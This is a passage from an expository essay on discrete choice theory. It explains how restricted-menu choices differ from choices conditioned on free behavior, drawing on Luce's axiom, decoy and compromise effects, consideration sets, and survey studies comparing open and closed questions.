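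Taken at face value, these numbers imply a restriction error of at least 0.10 for at least one pair, whatever people would choose from all three gambles. When choices come from a single menu, the odds of A against C must equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. The conditioned shares therefore cannot all match the pairwise shares of 59%, 72% and 51%. Even if the differences are spread as evenly as possible, each is about ten percentage points. A mix of people who each rank the gambles consistently could produce all three pairwise shares, so the error can arise even if no one is inconsistent.

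### The one shape of noise that works

Similar options have correlated utilities. Whatever makes a traveler like the red bus today also makes the blue bus attractive. But most random utility models violate the axiom even when the options' utilities are independent.

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the kind of model that Harrison and colleagues later used, in which each option's total is a fixed value u_i plus random noise. In the simplest version, the noise is independent across options and has the same normal distribution for each. In the 1960s, Holman and Marley found that this model satisfies Luce's axiom on every menu if the noise instead has a double exponential distribution. The probability that option i's total is at most t is then exp(−v_i e^(−t)), where v_i = e^(u_i).

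Multiplying the density for option i by the probabilities that every other member of S stays below t gives the density for i winning within S with a total of t:

v_i e^(−t) × exp(−V e^(−t)), where V is the sum of the v_j over S.

Only the first factor, v_i, depends on which option wins. So for any two members i and j of S, the odds of i winning rather than j are v_i to v_j, whatever the winning total. Whether the overall favorite lies in S depends only on how that total compares with the totals outside S. Conditioning on the favorite being in S therefore leaves these odds unchanged and gives the same choice probabilities as restricting the menu to S.

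Yellott (1977) asked in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* whether noise distributions other than the double exponential, which Harrison and colleagues assumed, also match Luce's axiom. Some do when every menu is a pair, but none do once there are also menus of three.

Yellott also derived the double exponential from a requirement that sounds much weaker. Someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when offered k identical servings of each. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the double exponential guarantees this. But the derivation assumes that each identical cup has its own independent noise, the same assumption that fails for the buses. If all servings of a drink shared the same noise, extra servings would not change the choice probabilities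 under any distribution.

Researchers could easily mistake normal noise for double exponential noise. Luce published a table showing that the two give almost identical predictions for pairs, but their predictions diverge for rare actions. Suppose a customer nearly always wants curry, and values are measured in standard deviations of the difference in noise between two dishes. Salad is 4 units below curry, and soup is 4.5 units below. Under normal noise, salad beats curry about once in 32,000 choices and soup does about once in 294,000, so when the customer doesn't choose curry, they choose salad about 90% of the time. If salad and soup are the only dishes, the half-unit difference between them means the customer chooses salad only 69% of the time. The restriction error is about 0.21, although the dishes are unrelated and the customer's values never change.

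This is because the upper tail of a normal curve shrinks by a larger factor with each further unit. Four units out, a further half unit makes an event nine times rarer. The upper tail of the double exponential shrinks by about the same factor with each unit, so a small lead matters no more in rare cases than in common ones.

### Mixed populations

Even customers who each obey Luce's axiom exactly can break it as a group. Let π_i be person i's share of the population and P_i(S) the probability that this person, facing the full menu, chooses something in S. Since the axiom holds for each individual, P_i(x | S) is the person's split within S on either menu. The two distributions for the population are

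P_T(x | S) = Σ_i π_i P_i(S) P_i(x | S) / Σ_i π_i P_i(S)

and

P_S(x) = Σ_i π_i P_i(x | S).

Conditioning weights people by how often they enter S, while restricting weights all of them by their share of the population.

Suppose the canteen wants to know how customers steal lunch. They can walk out with a full tray or hide food under a napkin at the till. One percent of customers steal on one visit in 100, and 90% of their thefts are walkouts. The other 99% steal on one visit in 100,000 and hide the food 90% of the time. Ten million visits, spread evenly over the customers, would give roughly these totals:

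| Customers | Visits | Thefts | Walkouts | Hidden food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual thieves (1%) | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Everyone else (99%) | 9,900,000 | 99 | 10 | 89 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 1,099 | 910 | 189 |

Walkouts make up 83% of real thefts. Suppose an experimenter asks a random sample of customers to steal lunch by one method or the other. Even if the request doesn't change which method anyone prefers, only about 11% walk out (0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10%), so the restriction error is 0.72. The experiment accurately measures how the average customer would steal, but the 1% of customers who usually choose to walk out commit most of the real thefts.

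Subtracting one formula from the other shows what drives the gap:

P_T(x | S) − P_S(x) = Cov(P_i(S), P_i(x | S)) / P_T(S),

where Cov is the covariance across the population. If people who enter S often split their choices in the same way as people who seldom do, the covariance is zero and so is the error. Otherwise, the gap depends on how widely people differ in their splits and on how widely their rates of entering S vary relative to the average rate.

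People's rates of choosing from S can vary much more, relative to the average, when such choices are rare. If the average person chooses from S half the time, nobody can do so at more than twice the average rate, but if the average is one in 10,000, somebody could do so at 10,000 times that rate. The gap in the canteen example would have been small if the two groups had chosen from S on 90% and 50% of visits. With the same splits as before, conditioning would have given 11.4% and restricting 10.8%. Rarity does not guarantee a large gap, since a rare action may be equally rare for everyone. But a few people plausibly account for a disproportionate share of many rare actions, such as crimes, and they may well go about them differently from others.

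The index i can also stand for one person's moods or situations, with π_i as the share of time spent in each. Someone who is furious 1% of the time may send nearly all of their abusive emails in that state, and write them quite differently from the ones they would write if told to while calm. Testing the same person on both menus would not remove the error, because they would be calm during most of the tests. Rieskamp and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two explanations of the similarity effect. In elimination by aspects, one person's attention shifts between attributes, while in the mixed logit model, the importance of each attribute is fixed for each person but differs between people.

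The bus example is a mixture in which half the travelers always drive and half always take a bus of random color. On the full menu, drivers always choose from the set of car and red bus, while bus riders do so half the time. Conditioning on that set therefore gives drivers twice the weight of bus riders, and the ratio of car to red bus is two to one. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, under quite general assumptions, a mixed logit model can approximate any random utility model. Mixtures of people who obey Luce's axiom can therefore produce nearly every pattern that stable preferences produce, including the similarity effect.

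### Reweighting the participants

Under these formulas, the experimenter can recover the conditioned distribution by averaging participants' restricted choices, weighting each by P_i(S). But these weights are each person's rate of the rare behavior, which is harder to measure than the overall rate. To estimate a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 30%, a researcher needs to observe around ten real thefts, which takes about a million visits by the customers in question.

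Only the relative rates matter, but errors in them can greatly change the estimate. Habitual thieves steal 1,000 times as often as the others. An experimenter who thought the ratio was 100 would calculate that 50% of thefts are walkouts, instead of 83%. Asking people how often they steal is cheaper than watching them, but the experimenter would need to get an accurate ratio from people who have a reason to lie.

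Recruiting one participant from the record of each real theft would give the right weights. About 91% of the recruits would be habitual thieves, because habitual thieves commit 91% of the thefts. Each recruit could make many restricted choices, which would reduce the noise in the estimate of that person's split. But the canteen would first have to wait for the thefts, and each theft already shows one free choice between walking out and hiding the food. If the variation comes from moods, recruiting the right person is not enough, since the mood has usually passed by the time of the experiment.

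### What random utility still guarantees

Some limits hold however people differ. One is regularity, which any mixture of consistent choosers obeys: removing options never lowers the share of an option that remains. The most that x can gain is the share of people whose first choice has disappeared, so

P_T(x) ≤ P_S(x) ≤ P_T(x) + 1 − P_T(S).

When the menu is car and red bus, the limits on the car's share are 1/2 and 3/4. The true share is 1/2, the lower limit, because every traveler who would have taken the blue bus takes the red bus instead. In general, if S covers 95% of free choices, the limits keep the restriction error below 0.05. For actions as rare as the canteen thefts, the limits rule out almost nothing.

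Regularity also lets us use restricted choices to put an upper bound on unrestricted ones. If 2% of people told to choose from S take x, at most 2% take x when free to do anything. For rare actions, this bound is usually far too high to be informative. In the canteen, the experiment shows that customers walk out on at most 11% of visits, but they actually do so on about one visit in 11,000.

McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) explain in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* that if regularity holds for every individual, it also holds for the population average, because it is a set of linear inequalities. Another rule, the multiplicative inequality, can fail for the average even when it holds for every individual. Under this rule, an option's share on a menu of three is at least the product of its shares against each of the other two. The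 rule holds for elimination by aspects and for any random utility model with independent noise. Decoys can break regularity, but across 32 kinds of choice the experiment's evidence as a whole favored both regularity and random utility.

A variation on one of their examples shows how the inequality can fail for a group. One customer always ranks soup last and flips a coin between curry and salad. Another always ranks curry last and flips a coin between salad and soup. Each chooses salad half the time from all three dishes. Each also chooses salad half the time against one rival and always against the other, so the product is one half and the inequality just holds. Over the two customers together, salad wins 3/4 of the time against each rival. The product is then 9/16, which is more than salad's share of one half from all three dishes. Researchers who use this inequality to predict a group's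 choices can therefore get a lower bound that is too high, even when every member satisfies the inequality.

Menus between S and T can tighten the limits that do survive. For four options w, x, y and z, random utility requires

P_{x,y}(x) ≥ P_{x,y,z}(x) + P_{x,y,w}(x) − P_T(x),

because the difference between the two sides is the probability that x beats y but loses to both z and w. In the original canteen, full-menu choices alone put salad's share against soup anywhere from 20% to 90%. Suppose the canteen also tries a day without curry, when the curry eaters switch to soup, and a day without sandwiches, when the sandwich eaters switch to salad. Salad then gets 20% on the first day and 50% on the second, so its share against soup must be at least 20% + 50% − 20%, or 50%. The same calculation for soup also gives at least 50%, so the split has to be even.

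Two extra menus are enough to answer the question here because, under each one, customers who lose their favorite switch directly to an option in S. When people rarely choose anything in S, most of those who lose their favorite switch to another common action outside S. The experimenter would have to remove nearly everything people normally do before learning much from the intermediate menus about how people divide within S.

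## Decoys, compromises and options that are visible but forbidden

Random utility's limits on restricted choices assume that changing the menu doesn't change anyone's ranking of the options. Under those limits, removing an option that 2% of people choose causes a restriction error of at most 0.02. But since the early 1980s, psychologists and marketing researchers have found cases where removing an option that almost nobody chose changed many other people's choices.

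### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between products with two numerical attributes. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 and was rated only 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, since the first costs the same and has a higher rating. The second also has a higher rating but costs more, so only the first is clearly a better buy than the third. Researchers call the third beer the decoy, the first the target and the second the competitor.

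Adding a decoy raised the target's share by nine percentage points on average across six kinds of product, even though students picked the decoys about 2% of the time. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%. This is called the decoy effect, the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect.

Suppose adding an option to menu S produces menu T and raises the share of an option x that was already on S, so that P_T(x) > P_S(x). This violates regularity, so no random utility model can fit the choices. It also violates Luce's axiom, which requires P_T(x) to equal P_T(S) × P_S(x), a product that cannot exceed P_S(x). Dividing P_T(x) by P_T(S) cannot make it smaller, so the conditioned share of x exceeds its restricted share by at least P_T(x) − P_S(x), which is therefore a minimum for the restriction error.

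Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, tested this with real goods. They told students that some of them would win $6, which they could trade for a pen. When the only pen was an elegant Cross, 36% of 106 students chose it. Another 115 students could also choose an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand. Of these, 2% chose the unattractive pen, 46% chose the Cross and 52% kept the money. The Cross pen's conditioned share is therefore 46/98, or 47%, and the restriction error is 0.11, more than five times the share who chose the unattractive pen. A ten-point difference between groups of this size is weak evidence alone, but other experiments found larger differences.

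In *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), students chose between a car with a smoother ride and one with better mileage. One group saw only these two cars, and two other groups also saw a decoy slightly worse than one of them.

| Menu | Smooth car | Economical car | Decoy | Smooth car's share, ignoring the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 39% | 61% | – | 39% |
| With a decoy worse than the smooth car | 62% | 33% | 5% | 65% |
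| With a decoy worse than the economical car | 23% | 76% | 1% | 23% |

If S is the first two cars, the restriction error is 0.26 for one of the larger menus and 0.16 for the other, in opposite directions. The conditioned shares from the two larger menus are therefore 42 percentage points apart, so any single share measured by offering only the two cars must be at least 21 points away from one of them.

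Testing the same people on both menus may hide part of the effect. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with decoys and 53% without, a gap of three points, compared with nine points between separate groups. They attributed the smaller gap to students repeating their earlier answers.

### Compromises

People also tend to favor an option that lies between two others. Simonson and Tversky showed students pictures and catalog descriptions of Minolta cameras. Students split evenly between a camera at $170 and one at $240. When the menu also included a camera at $470, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share, conditioned on the two cheaper cameras, is 57/79, or 72%. Its share on the restricted menu is 50%, so the restriction error is 0.22.

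Here the middle camera's share of all choices rose, from 50% to 57%, as a decoy's target would. Tversky and Simonson proposed a weaker definition in 1993, which McCausland and colleagues state formally. Let y lie between x and z on every attribute, and let T contain all three. The compromise effect occurs if

P_{x,y}(y) < P_T(y) / [P_T(x) + P_T(y)],

and if the same holds with z in place of x. The right-hand side is y's conditioned share within {x, y}, and the left-hand side is its restricted share. The effect is therefore a restriction error by definition, with the middle option doing worse on the restricted menu. It breaks IIA because the odds of y against x change with the menu. It need not break regularity, which concerns y's share of all choices. That share can fall when z arrives, as long as x's share falls by a larger proportion.

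This happened when Simonson and Tversky offered students cassette players. The students split 45% to 55% between a $40 Emerson and a $65 Sony. When the menu also included a $150 Sony, the shares were 9%, 48% and 43%. Both cheaper players lost share, so regularity held for this pair. But the $65 Sony's conditioned share was 48/(9 + 48), or 84%, compared with 55% on the restricted menu, an error of 0.29.

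Fixed rankings could produce those figures, but only if 36% of students ranked the $150 player first, the $40 player second and the $65 player last. Some shoppers may want either the best or the cheapest, but it is hard to believe that more than a third do. Simonson and Tversky argue that, under plausible assumptions about tastes, a new expensive model should take more from the mid-priced one than from the cheapest. They found the opposite in many categories. In several of these, people choosing from a menu of three avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price, a pattern Simonson and Tversky call polarization.

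### How robust the effects are

Most of the early experiments gave people numbers to compare. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the decoy effect may be confined to such comparisons, such as between toaster ovens when one has a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. They typically found no effect when people tasted a drink or when a photo showed the quality of a hotel room. In one test, participants chose between pictures of fruit, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. They also failed to find the effect when they repeated several earlier experiments that had found it with physical objects or shapes, including work by Simonson and Tversky. In the same year, Yang and Lynn independently reported that decoys failed when products were shown as images or described in words. Adding a generic cola to a choice between Coca-Cola and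 Sprite did not help Coca-Cola.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these tests could not have worked. According to Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, they argued that people must be able to notice that the target beats the decoy, and that the decoy must not be repellent in itself, like a rotten apple. They also pointed out that a decoy has little influence on people who already strongly prefer one of the other two options. Someone who loves Coca-Cola and dislikes Sprite, for example, will choose the same way whatever else is on the shelf. This is a reasonable defense of the effect's existence, but it concedes substantial limits on when the effect occurs.

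The largest recent test partly supports both sides. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed their methods in advance and recruited 2,293 people online, who chose among goods such as paper towels, laptops and apartments. They varied whether people saw numbers or bar charts, how the table was laid out, and the order of the options. People chose the target significantly more often than the competitor in 23 of 24 conditions, and about 1.5 times as often overall. Excluding choices of the decoy, the target's share was 62% with numbers and 58% with charts. The effect was weaker without numbers, as Frederick and colleagues would expect, but it did not disappear. However, bar charts still present two attributes in an orderly way, which is much closer to showing people a table of numbers than to showing them a bruised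 orange.

These figures can be turned into a minimum restriction error. Each good had two main versions, X and Y, and the decoy was worse than X for some people and worse than Y for others. Let a be X's conditioned share with the first decoy and b its share with the second. If both decoys appear equally often, the target's average share is

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Whatever X's share would be without a decoy, its distances from a and b add up to at least a − b, so the average restriction error is at least the target's average share minus one half. This lower bound is about 0.10 for the whole experiment and ranges from 0.04 in the weakest condition to 0.20 in the strongest.

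The meta-analysis *Where are the context effects?* covers 23 papers with 29,538 observations and separates two effects that older work often conflated. Adding a decoy, compromise or similar option reliably changed the share of one existing option relative to another, which violates IIA. Decoys and compromises only weakly raised an option's share of all choices, so violations of regularity are much less robust. The first result matters more for whether restricted choices match conditioned ones, because the relative share of two options on the larger menu is their share conditioned on one of them being chosen.

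Experiments that test regularity directly support the same conclusion. McCausland and colleagues found overall support for regularity across 32 kinds of choice, including several designed to elicit decoy or compromise effects. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues had 141 people choose repeatedly from every menu that could be made from five lotteries, and found strong evidence against random utility for only four people. However, those lotteries were meant to provoke a different kind of inconsistency, so the result is better evidence of how often people violate random utility in general than of how decoys affect them.

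The size of these effects is less clear when something is at stake. Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects in marketing journals and found that most of the tests were unrealistic, above all because the choices had no economic consequences. Among studies that compared real with hypothetical purchases, one found a stronger decoy effect for real purchases, two found a weaker compromise effect, and another found no clear difference in the compromise effect. A restriction error measured in a survey of hypothetical choices may therefore be too large or too small, depending on which effect causes it.

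Sometimes a decoy drives people away from the option it resembles, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Itamar Simonson suggested in 2014 that an inferior option can taint the similar one beside it. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports that the effect is more likely when attributes are not given as numbers, and that it may depend on how people's eyes move between the options and where the options are on the screen. Lang notes that it is rare in choices between products. If hardly anyone takes the decoy, repulsion also breaks regularity, since whatever the target loses must go to the competitor. Repulsion makes the restriction error harder to correct because it reverses the error's direction, so an experimenter who assumed attraction and adjusted for it would make the estimate worse.

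### Options that people can see but not choose

A canteen can restrict its menu by taking curry off the board or by leaving it there with a "sold out" sticker. The available dishes are the same either way, but students in a study by Simonson treated such cases differently. They chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. Some also saw a third battery that they were told they could not have.

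| What students saw | Chose the 12-hour battery | Chose the 14-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| The two batteries only | 57% | 43% |
| Also an unavailable 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk | 66% | 34% |
| Also an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

Each battery was chosen most often when the unavailable battery made it the middle option. Its share differed by 26 percentage points between the two versions with an unavailable battery, far more than chance would explain in groups of about 120. The third battery cannot have caused this by drawing buyers away from one of the others, since no one could choose it. Similarly, the share of students choosing an apartment six miles away rose from 50% to 66% when they also saw an unavailable apartment that was closer but in worse condition.

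So P_S is not a single distribution until the experimenter specifies what else people can see. The total variation distance between two ways of presenting the same two batteries was 0.26, as large as many of the restriction errors above. If seeing an extreme option is enough to produce a compromise effect, leaving the forbidden options on display should reduce some of those errors by bringing people's restricted choices closer to the conditioned distribution. Simonson's experiment does not test this, because no group was free to take the third battery. A display also would not correct for people who wanted a forbidden option, whose choices within S may still differ from those of people who wanted something in S all along.

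Knowing about the missing option does not seem to be enough to remove the restriction error. Simonson and Tversky had students study five microwave ovens from a catalog before choosing among some of them. Of the students offered an Emerson and a Panasonic, both at 35% off, 43% took the Panasonic. Other students could also choose a larger Panasonic at 10% off, and 27% of them took the Emerson, 60% the first Panasonic and 13% the larger one. Among those who took one of the first two ovens, 69% therefore chose the Panasonic. The restriction error is 0.26, even though everyone who chose from the smaller menu had recently read about the missing oven.

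Earlier choices can also affect later ones. In another of their experiments, students chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. In the first few choices, an extra coupon cost one group $15 in cash and the other group $5. Both groups then chose between the same pairs of gifts, in which an extra coupon cost $10. In the $15 group, 47% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 73% in the $5 group. The students knew that one of them, picked at random, would receive the gift they had chosen. Results from a restricted menu may therefore depend on which menus participants saw just before it, even if nothing from those menus is still visible.

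In these experiments the unavailable options were no better overall than the available ones, whereas a real prohibition usually removes something that people would have preferred. The closest laboratory equivalent is the phantom decoy, an unavailable option that beats one of the available options outright. Simonson and Tversky tried several of these, and the option that the phantom beat sometimes lost share, sometimes gained it, and sometimes did not change. They thought the result depended on the product, on the phantom's position, and on why people believed it was unavailable. Lang reports that researchers have since observed phantom effects in real settings, but found almost no work on what makes them stronger or weaker, apart from two studies in which an out-of-stock product had less influence on people who knew the category well. This uncertainty about phantom effects is a problem for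 studies that forbid common actions in order to observe rare ones, because the forbidden actions are then nearly always what the participants would have preferred.

### Explanations, and what they predict when options disappear

Several explanations assume that people compare options with one another instead of valuing each on its own. Huber and colleagues considered a simple version based on range. The decoy rated 40 stretches the range of quality on the menu from 20 points to 30, which might make the competitor's 20-point lead over the target look smaller. If so, a decoy rated 30 should work even better. But moderate and extreme decoys of this kind both raised the target's share by about 13 points, so range alone cannot explain the effect.

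Hasan and colleagues describe a newer model that adds up comparisons between pairs of options and gives more weight to pairs with similar attributes. The $1.80 beer, the target, compares well with its decoy, and this comparison counts heavily because the two are so alike. Removing the decoy removes that comparison, so the target's share should fall. A forbidden decoy should still raise the target's share as long as people compare the two. The effect of position fits this idea, though the original model does not cover it. Hasan and colleagues found that the target's share was 66% when the options appeared in the order decoy, target, competitor, but only 56% in the order target, competitor, decoy, where the competitor separates the target from the similar decoy.

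Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason they could give for their choice. Being better than another option in every way is a good reason because it doesn't depend on taste, and a middle option is easy to defend to someone whose tastes are unknown. If so, removing a decoy takes away a reason, and the restriction error should be larger among people who expect to justify themselves. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. The smooth car's share was 59% with its own decoy and 29% with its rival's among students promised confidentiality, and 65% and 17% among those who expected an evaluation. But the compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger among those who expected an evaluation, a statistically insignificant difference, so the need for reasons explains decoys better than it explains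 compromises. People can still use an unavailable option to justify a choice, which would account for the results with the batteries.

Value normalization is a third approach, and borrows from the way neurons scale their responses to whatever else is present. In the model of Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, the value of an option x is a sum over every other option y and every attribute k:

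V(x) = Σ_y Σ_k x_k / (x_k + y_k).

Suppose salad scores 8 for health and 4 for taste, and soup scores 4 and 8. With nothing else on the menu, they tie, each with a value of 8/12 + 4/12, or 1. Now add a bland salad that scores 8 and 2. Comparison with the bland salad adds 8/16 + 4/6, or 1.17, to the first salad's value and 4/12 + 8/10, or 1.13, to the soup's, so the first salad moves slightly ahead until the bland one is removed.

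The same arithmetic applies to removing any option, whether or not another option beats it outright. Each removal takes one comparison away from every remaining option, and the gaps between their values stay the same only if those comparisons were all equally favorable. Restriction errors should therefore be normal, with decoys as an especially visible example. The sum includes only the options a person is considering, so a forbidden option would still affect the choice if the person keeps it in mind, but not if they stop thinking about it.

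## Attention, menu size and options people would not have thought of

What people keep in mind matters even more outside the laboratory, because free behavior is rarely a choice from a list. Someone with a free evening could do thousands of things but chooses among the few that come to mind. Economists call these few the consideration set. If m_T(C) is the probability that a person facing menu T considers exactly the options in C, then

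P_T(x) = Σ_C m_T(C) × (probability of choosing x when considering C),

where the sum runs over every set C within T.

An action can therefore be rare because few people think of it or because few of those who think of it choose it. Suppose a canteen's kitchen will make an omelette or dry toast on request, though neither is on the board. Every customer knows about the toast, and 1% order it. Only 2% think of asking for an omelette, but half of that 2% order one. Each dish accounts for 1% of orders, so the conditioned distribution over the two is 50:50. Now suppose the canteen serves only these two dishes and lists both on the board. Every customer now considers both, which changes the first factor in the formula. If 95% of customers choose the omelette, the restriction error is 0.45.

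Nothing in the order records would have warned the canteen of this, because 0.02 × 0.5 and 1 × 0.01 are the same number. (The few who think of omelettes may also be unusually fond of eggs, in which case listing the dish would help it less than the numbers suggest.)

### Restricting attention and restricting choice

Even without a board, limited attention can separate the two distributions. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, studied a simple model in which each option x comes to mind with a fixed probability γ(x), independently of the others, and the person takes the best option that does. Choosing x requires thinking of x and of nothing better:

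P_T(x) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y)), with the product over all y in T that the person prefers to x.

Take a customer who likes salad best, then curry, then soup. Salad comes to mind 20% of the time, curry 80% and soup 50%. The customer eats the favorite of the dishes that come to mind, or skips lunch if none do. The customer then eats salad on 20% of days, curry on 64% and soup on 8%. Conditioning on the choice being salad or soup gives salad a probability of 20/28, or 71%.

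If the curry runs out, salad stays at 20%, because the customer prefers salad to curry anyway. Soup rises from 8% to 40%, because the customer can no longer choose curry over it. Salad's share of the lunches eaten is then 33%. If the canteen instead lists both remaining dishes on a board that the customer always reads, salad's share is 100%. The restricted share can therefore be far below or far above the conditioned one, depending on how the canteen announces the restriction, even though the customer's ranking stays the same.

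Manzini and Mariotti proved that this lopsided response characterizes the model. Removing an option raises the probability of choosing those ranked below it but doesn't change the probability of choosing those ranked above it, and the size of the boost doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Regularity also holds as long as the γ's stay fixed, because removing curry never makes anyone less likely to think of soup. If a board makes some options more noticeable, the γ's change, and the limits that random utility puts on restricted choices no longer apply.

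A more general model, which the economists Brady and Rehbeck proposed in 2016, allows options to come to mind together. Every possible consideration set D has a fixed weight w(D), and people facing menu A consider D with probability

w(D) / Σ w(D′), with the sum over all sets D′ within A.

This is Luce's formula applied to the sets of options people consider instead of to their choices. If what people consider is independent of what they like, restricting the menu to S therefore has the same effect as conditioning on the person having considered nothing outside S. An observer of free behavior instead conditions on the person having chosen something in S, which includes people who thought of a common action outside S and turned it down. In the example, curry also came to mind on four-fifths of the days when the customer freely chose salad, and on none of the days when they freely chose soup.

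### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers have compared restricted and unrestricted choices for decades, though not in those terms. An open question lets people answer in their own words, and a closed one gives them a list. If S is the set of listed answers and Luce's axiom holds, switching from the open question to the closed one should multiply the share of every listed answer by the same factor, 1/P_T(S).

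Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott chose a hard case in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked one group of Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and only about 2% named the quality of public schools, pollution, legalized abortion or the energy shortage. Interviewers read these four problems to a second group and said people could name a different one if they preferred. In this group, 60% chose one of the four: 32% schools, 14% pollution, 8% abortion and 6% energy.

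The second group could give any answer the first group could, so a rare set of answers became popular without any real restriction. Attention is an obvious explanation. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, compare answering an open question to recalling items from memory and answering a closed one to recognizing them, which is easier. But a list may also lead people to think they are supposed to stay within it. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, conclude that adding an "other" answer generally doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to keep to the answers listed.

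The experiment provides almost no information about how people divide within the set. About 170 people heard the open question, so the 2% who gave an answer in the set were roughly four people, split evenly between schools and pollution. The total variation distance between their answers and the closed shares is 0.27, but four answers drawn at random from the closed shares would differ from those shares by 0.32 on average. Measuring the restriction error would require many more open interviews, as is usual when few open answers fall in the set.

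A menu is easier to study when its options are ones people often choose. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Its *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% chose the economy when interviewers read it in a list of five issues, but only 35% named it in response to an open question. Of the answers to the open question, 43% were not on the list, compared with 8% when people heard the list.

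Conditioning would predict most of the gap between 35% and 58%, which is often used to illustrate how much a list can matter. Pew Research Center's *November 2008 Re-Interview Survey Final Topline* (2008), which has the full results, gives 38% for the economy in a tally that accepted more than one answer per person.

| Issue | Volunteered | Chosen from the list | Conditioned share | Restricted share |
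|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 38% | 58% | 67.9% | 64.4% |
| Terrorism | 7% | 8% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| War in Iraq | 6% | 10% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Energy | 1% | 6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The last two columns divide each share by the total for the five issues. The restriction error is 0.07, and sampling noise alone would produce about 0.04 in groups of this size. Relative to the other four issues, the economy did slightly worse when people chose from the list than when they answered in their own words. Energy is the exception, because its share of all answers rose sixfold while the economy's rose by half, a difference too large to be chance. Energy was the rarest answer and gained the most, as it would if voters cared about it but few thought of it unprompted.

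The results for job preferences were quite different. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a list of five answers. Another group was asked an open question, and only about 40% of its responses matched those five answers. Under Luce's axiom, each of the five shares should therefore be about two and a half times as large in the list version. Yet high income had nearly the same share in both versions, about 12%, and so did job security, at about 7%. Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment rose from 21% in the open version to 59% in the list version, and chances for advancement rose from 2% to 17%. The restriction error is about 0.25.

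Similarity probably explains part of this. Many people who answered freely wanted work that was pleasant or satisfying, and "accomplishment" is the closest of the five listed answers. But it is harder to see why they would choose advancement, which hardly anyone had volunteered, unless the list made them think of it. The categories also differed slightly, since the researchers matched "accomplishment" with open answers about stimulating work. Schuman and Presser then repeated the experiment twice with a list based on people's own answers. The new categories covered only 58% of the open answers, and the shares still differed between the open and closed versions.

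*Other Problems with Polls* reports an even larger gap in another of Schuman and Presser's results. Asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it unprompted. Conditioning on the list could explain this gap only if more than 92% of the unprompted answers were not on it.

### What an open answer leaves out

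Open answers are an imperfect record of what comes to mind. Schwarz and Hippler point out that people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and may be unsure what kinds of answers the interviewer wants. In an example from Krosnick and Presser, far fewer people named crime as the most important national problem in an open question than in a closed one, presumably because they thought of it as a local matter. In such cases, people may have thought of the answer without giving it. However, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that open answers do, on balance, capture people's important concerns.

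All of these studies also record what people say rather than what they do. Someone who forgets energy policy during a phone call may still have had it in mind when voting. For actions, the better comparison would be with what people do when nobody has asked them anything.

An experimenter who wants both distributions from the same participants should observe free behavior first, because showing the restricted menu brings its options to mind and there is no reliable way to undo this afterwards. Pew Research Center usually puts open questions near the start of a survey for the same reason. People who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention ideas from those questions.

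In a passage quoted by Mystery Pollster (2006), Schuman and Scott recommended giving up the hope of measuring preferences "in an absolute sense", or even of ranking them, and relying instead on changes over time and differences between groups. Such comparisons can still be valid if a list distorts everyone's answers in the same way. Kalton and Schuman call this assumption often reasonable, but the job experiment is a counterexample. Men appeared to value pay and advancement more than women did when they chose from the list, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the two follow-up experiments, better-educated people chose job security less often from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern.

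Limited attention could produce differences like these. If men and women both rarely think of advancement, their answers to an open question will show no difference, however much their tastes differ. A list then reveals a real difference in preferences that has little effect on unrestricted behavior. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that answers to closed questions sometimes describe people more accurately than answers to open ones. That helps a researcher studying preferences, but not one who wants to know what people do unprompted.

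### When looking at the options takes effort

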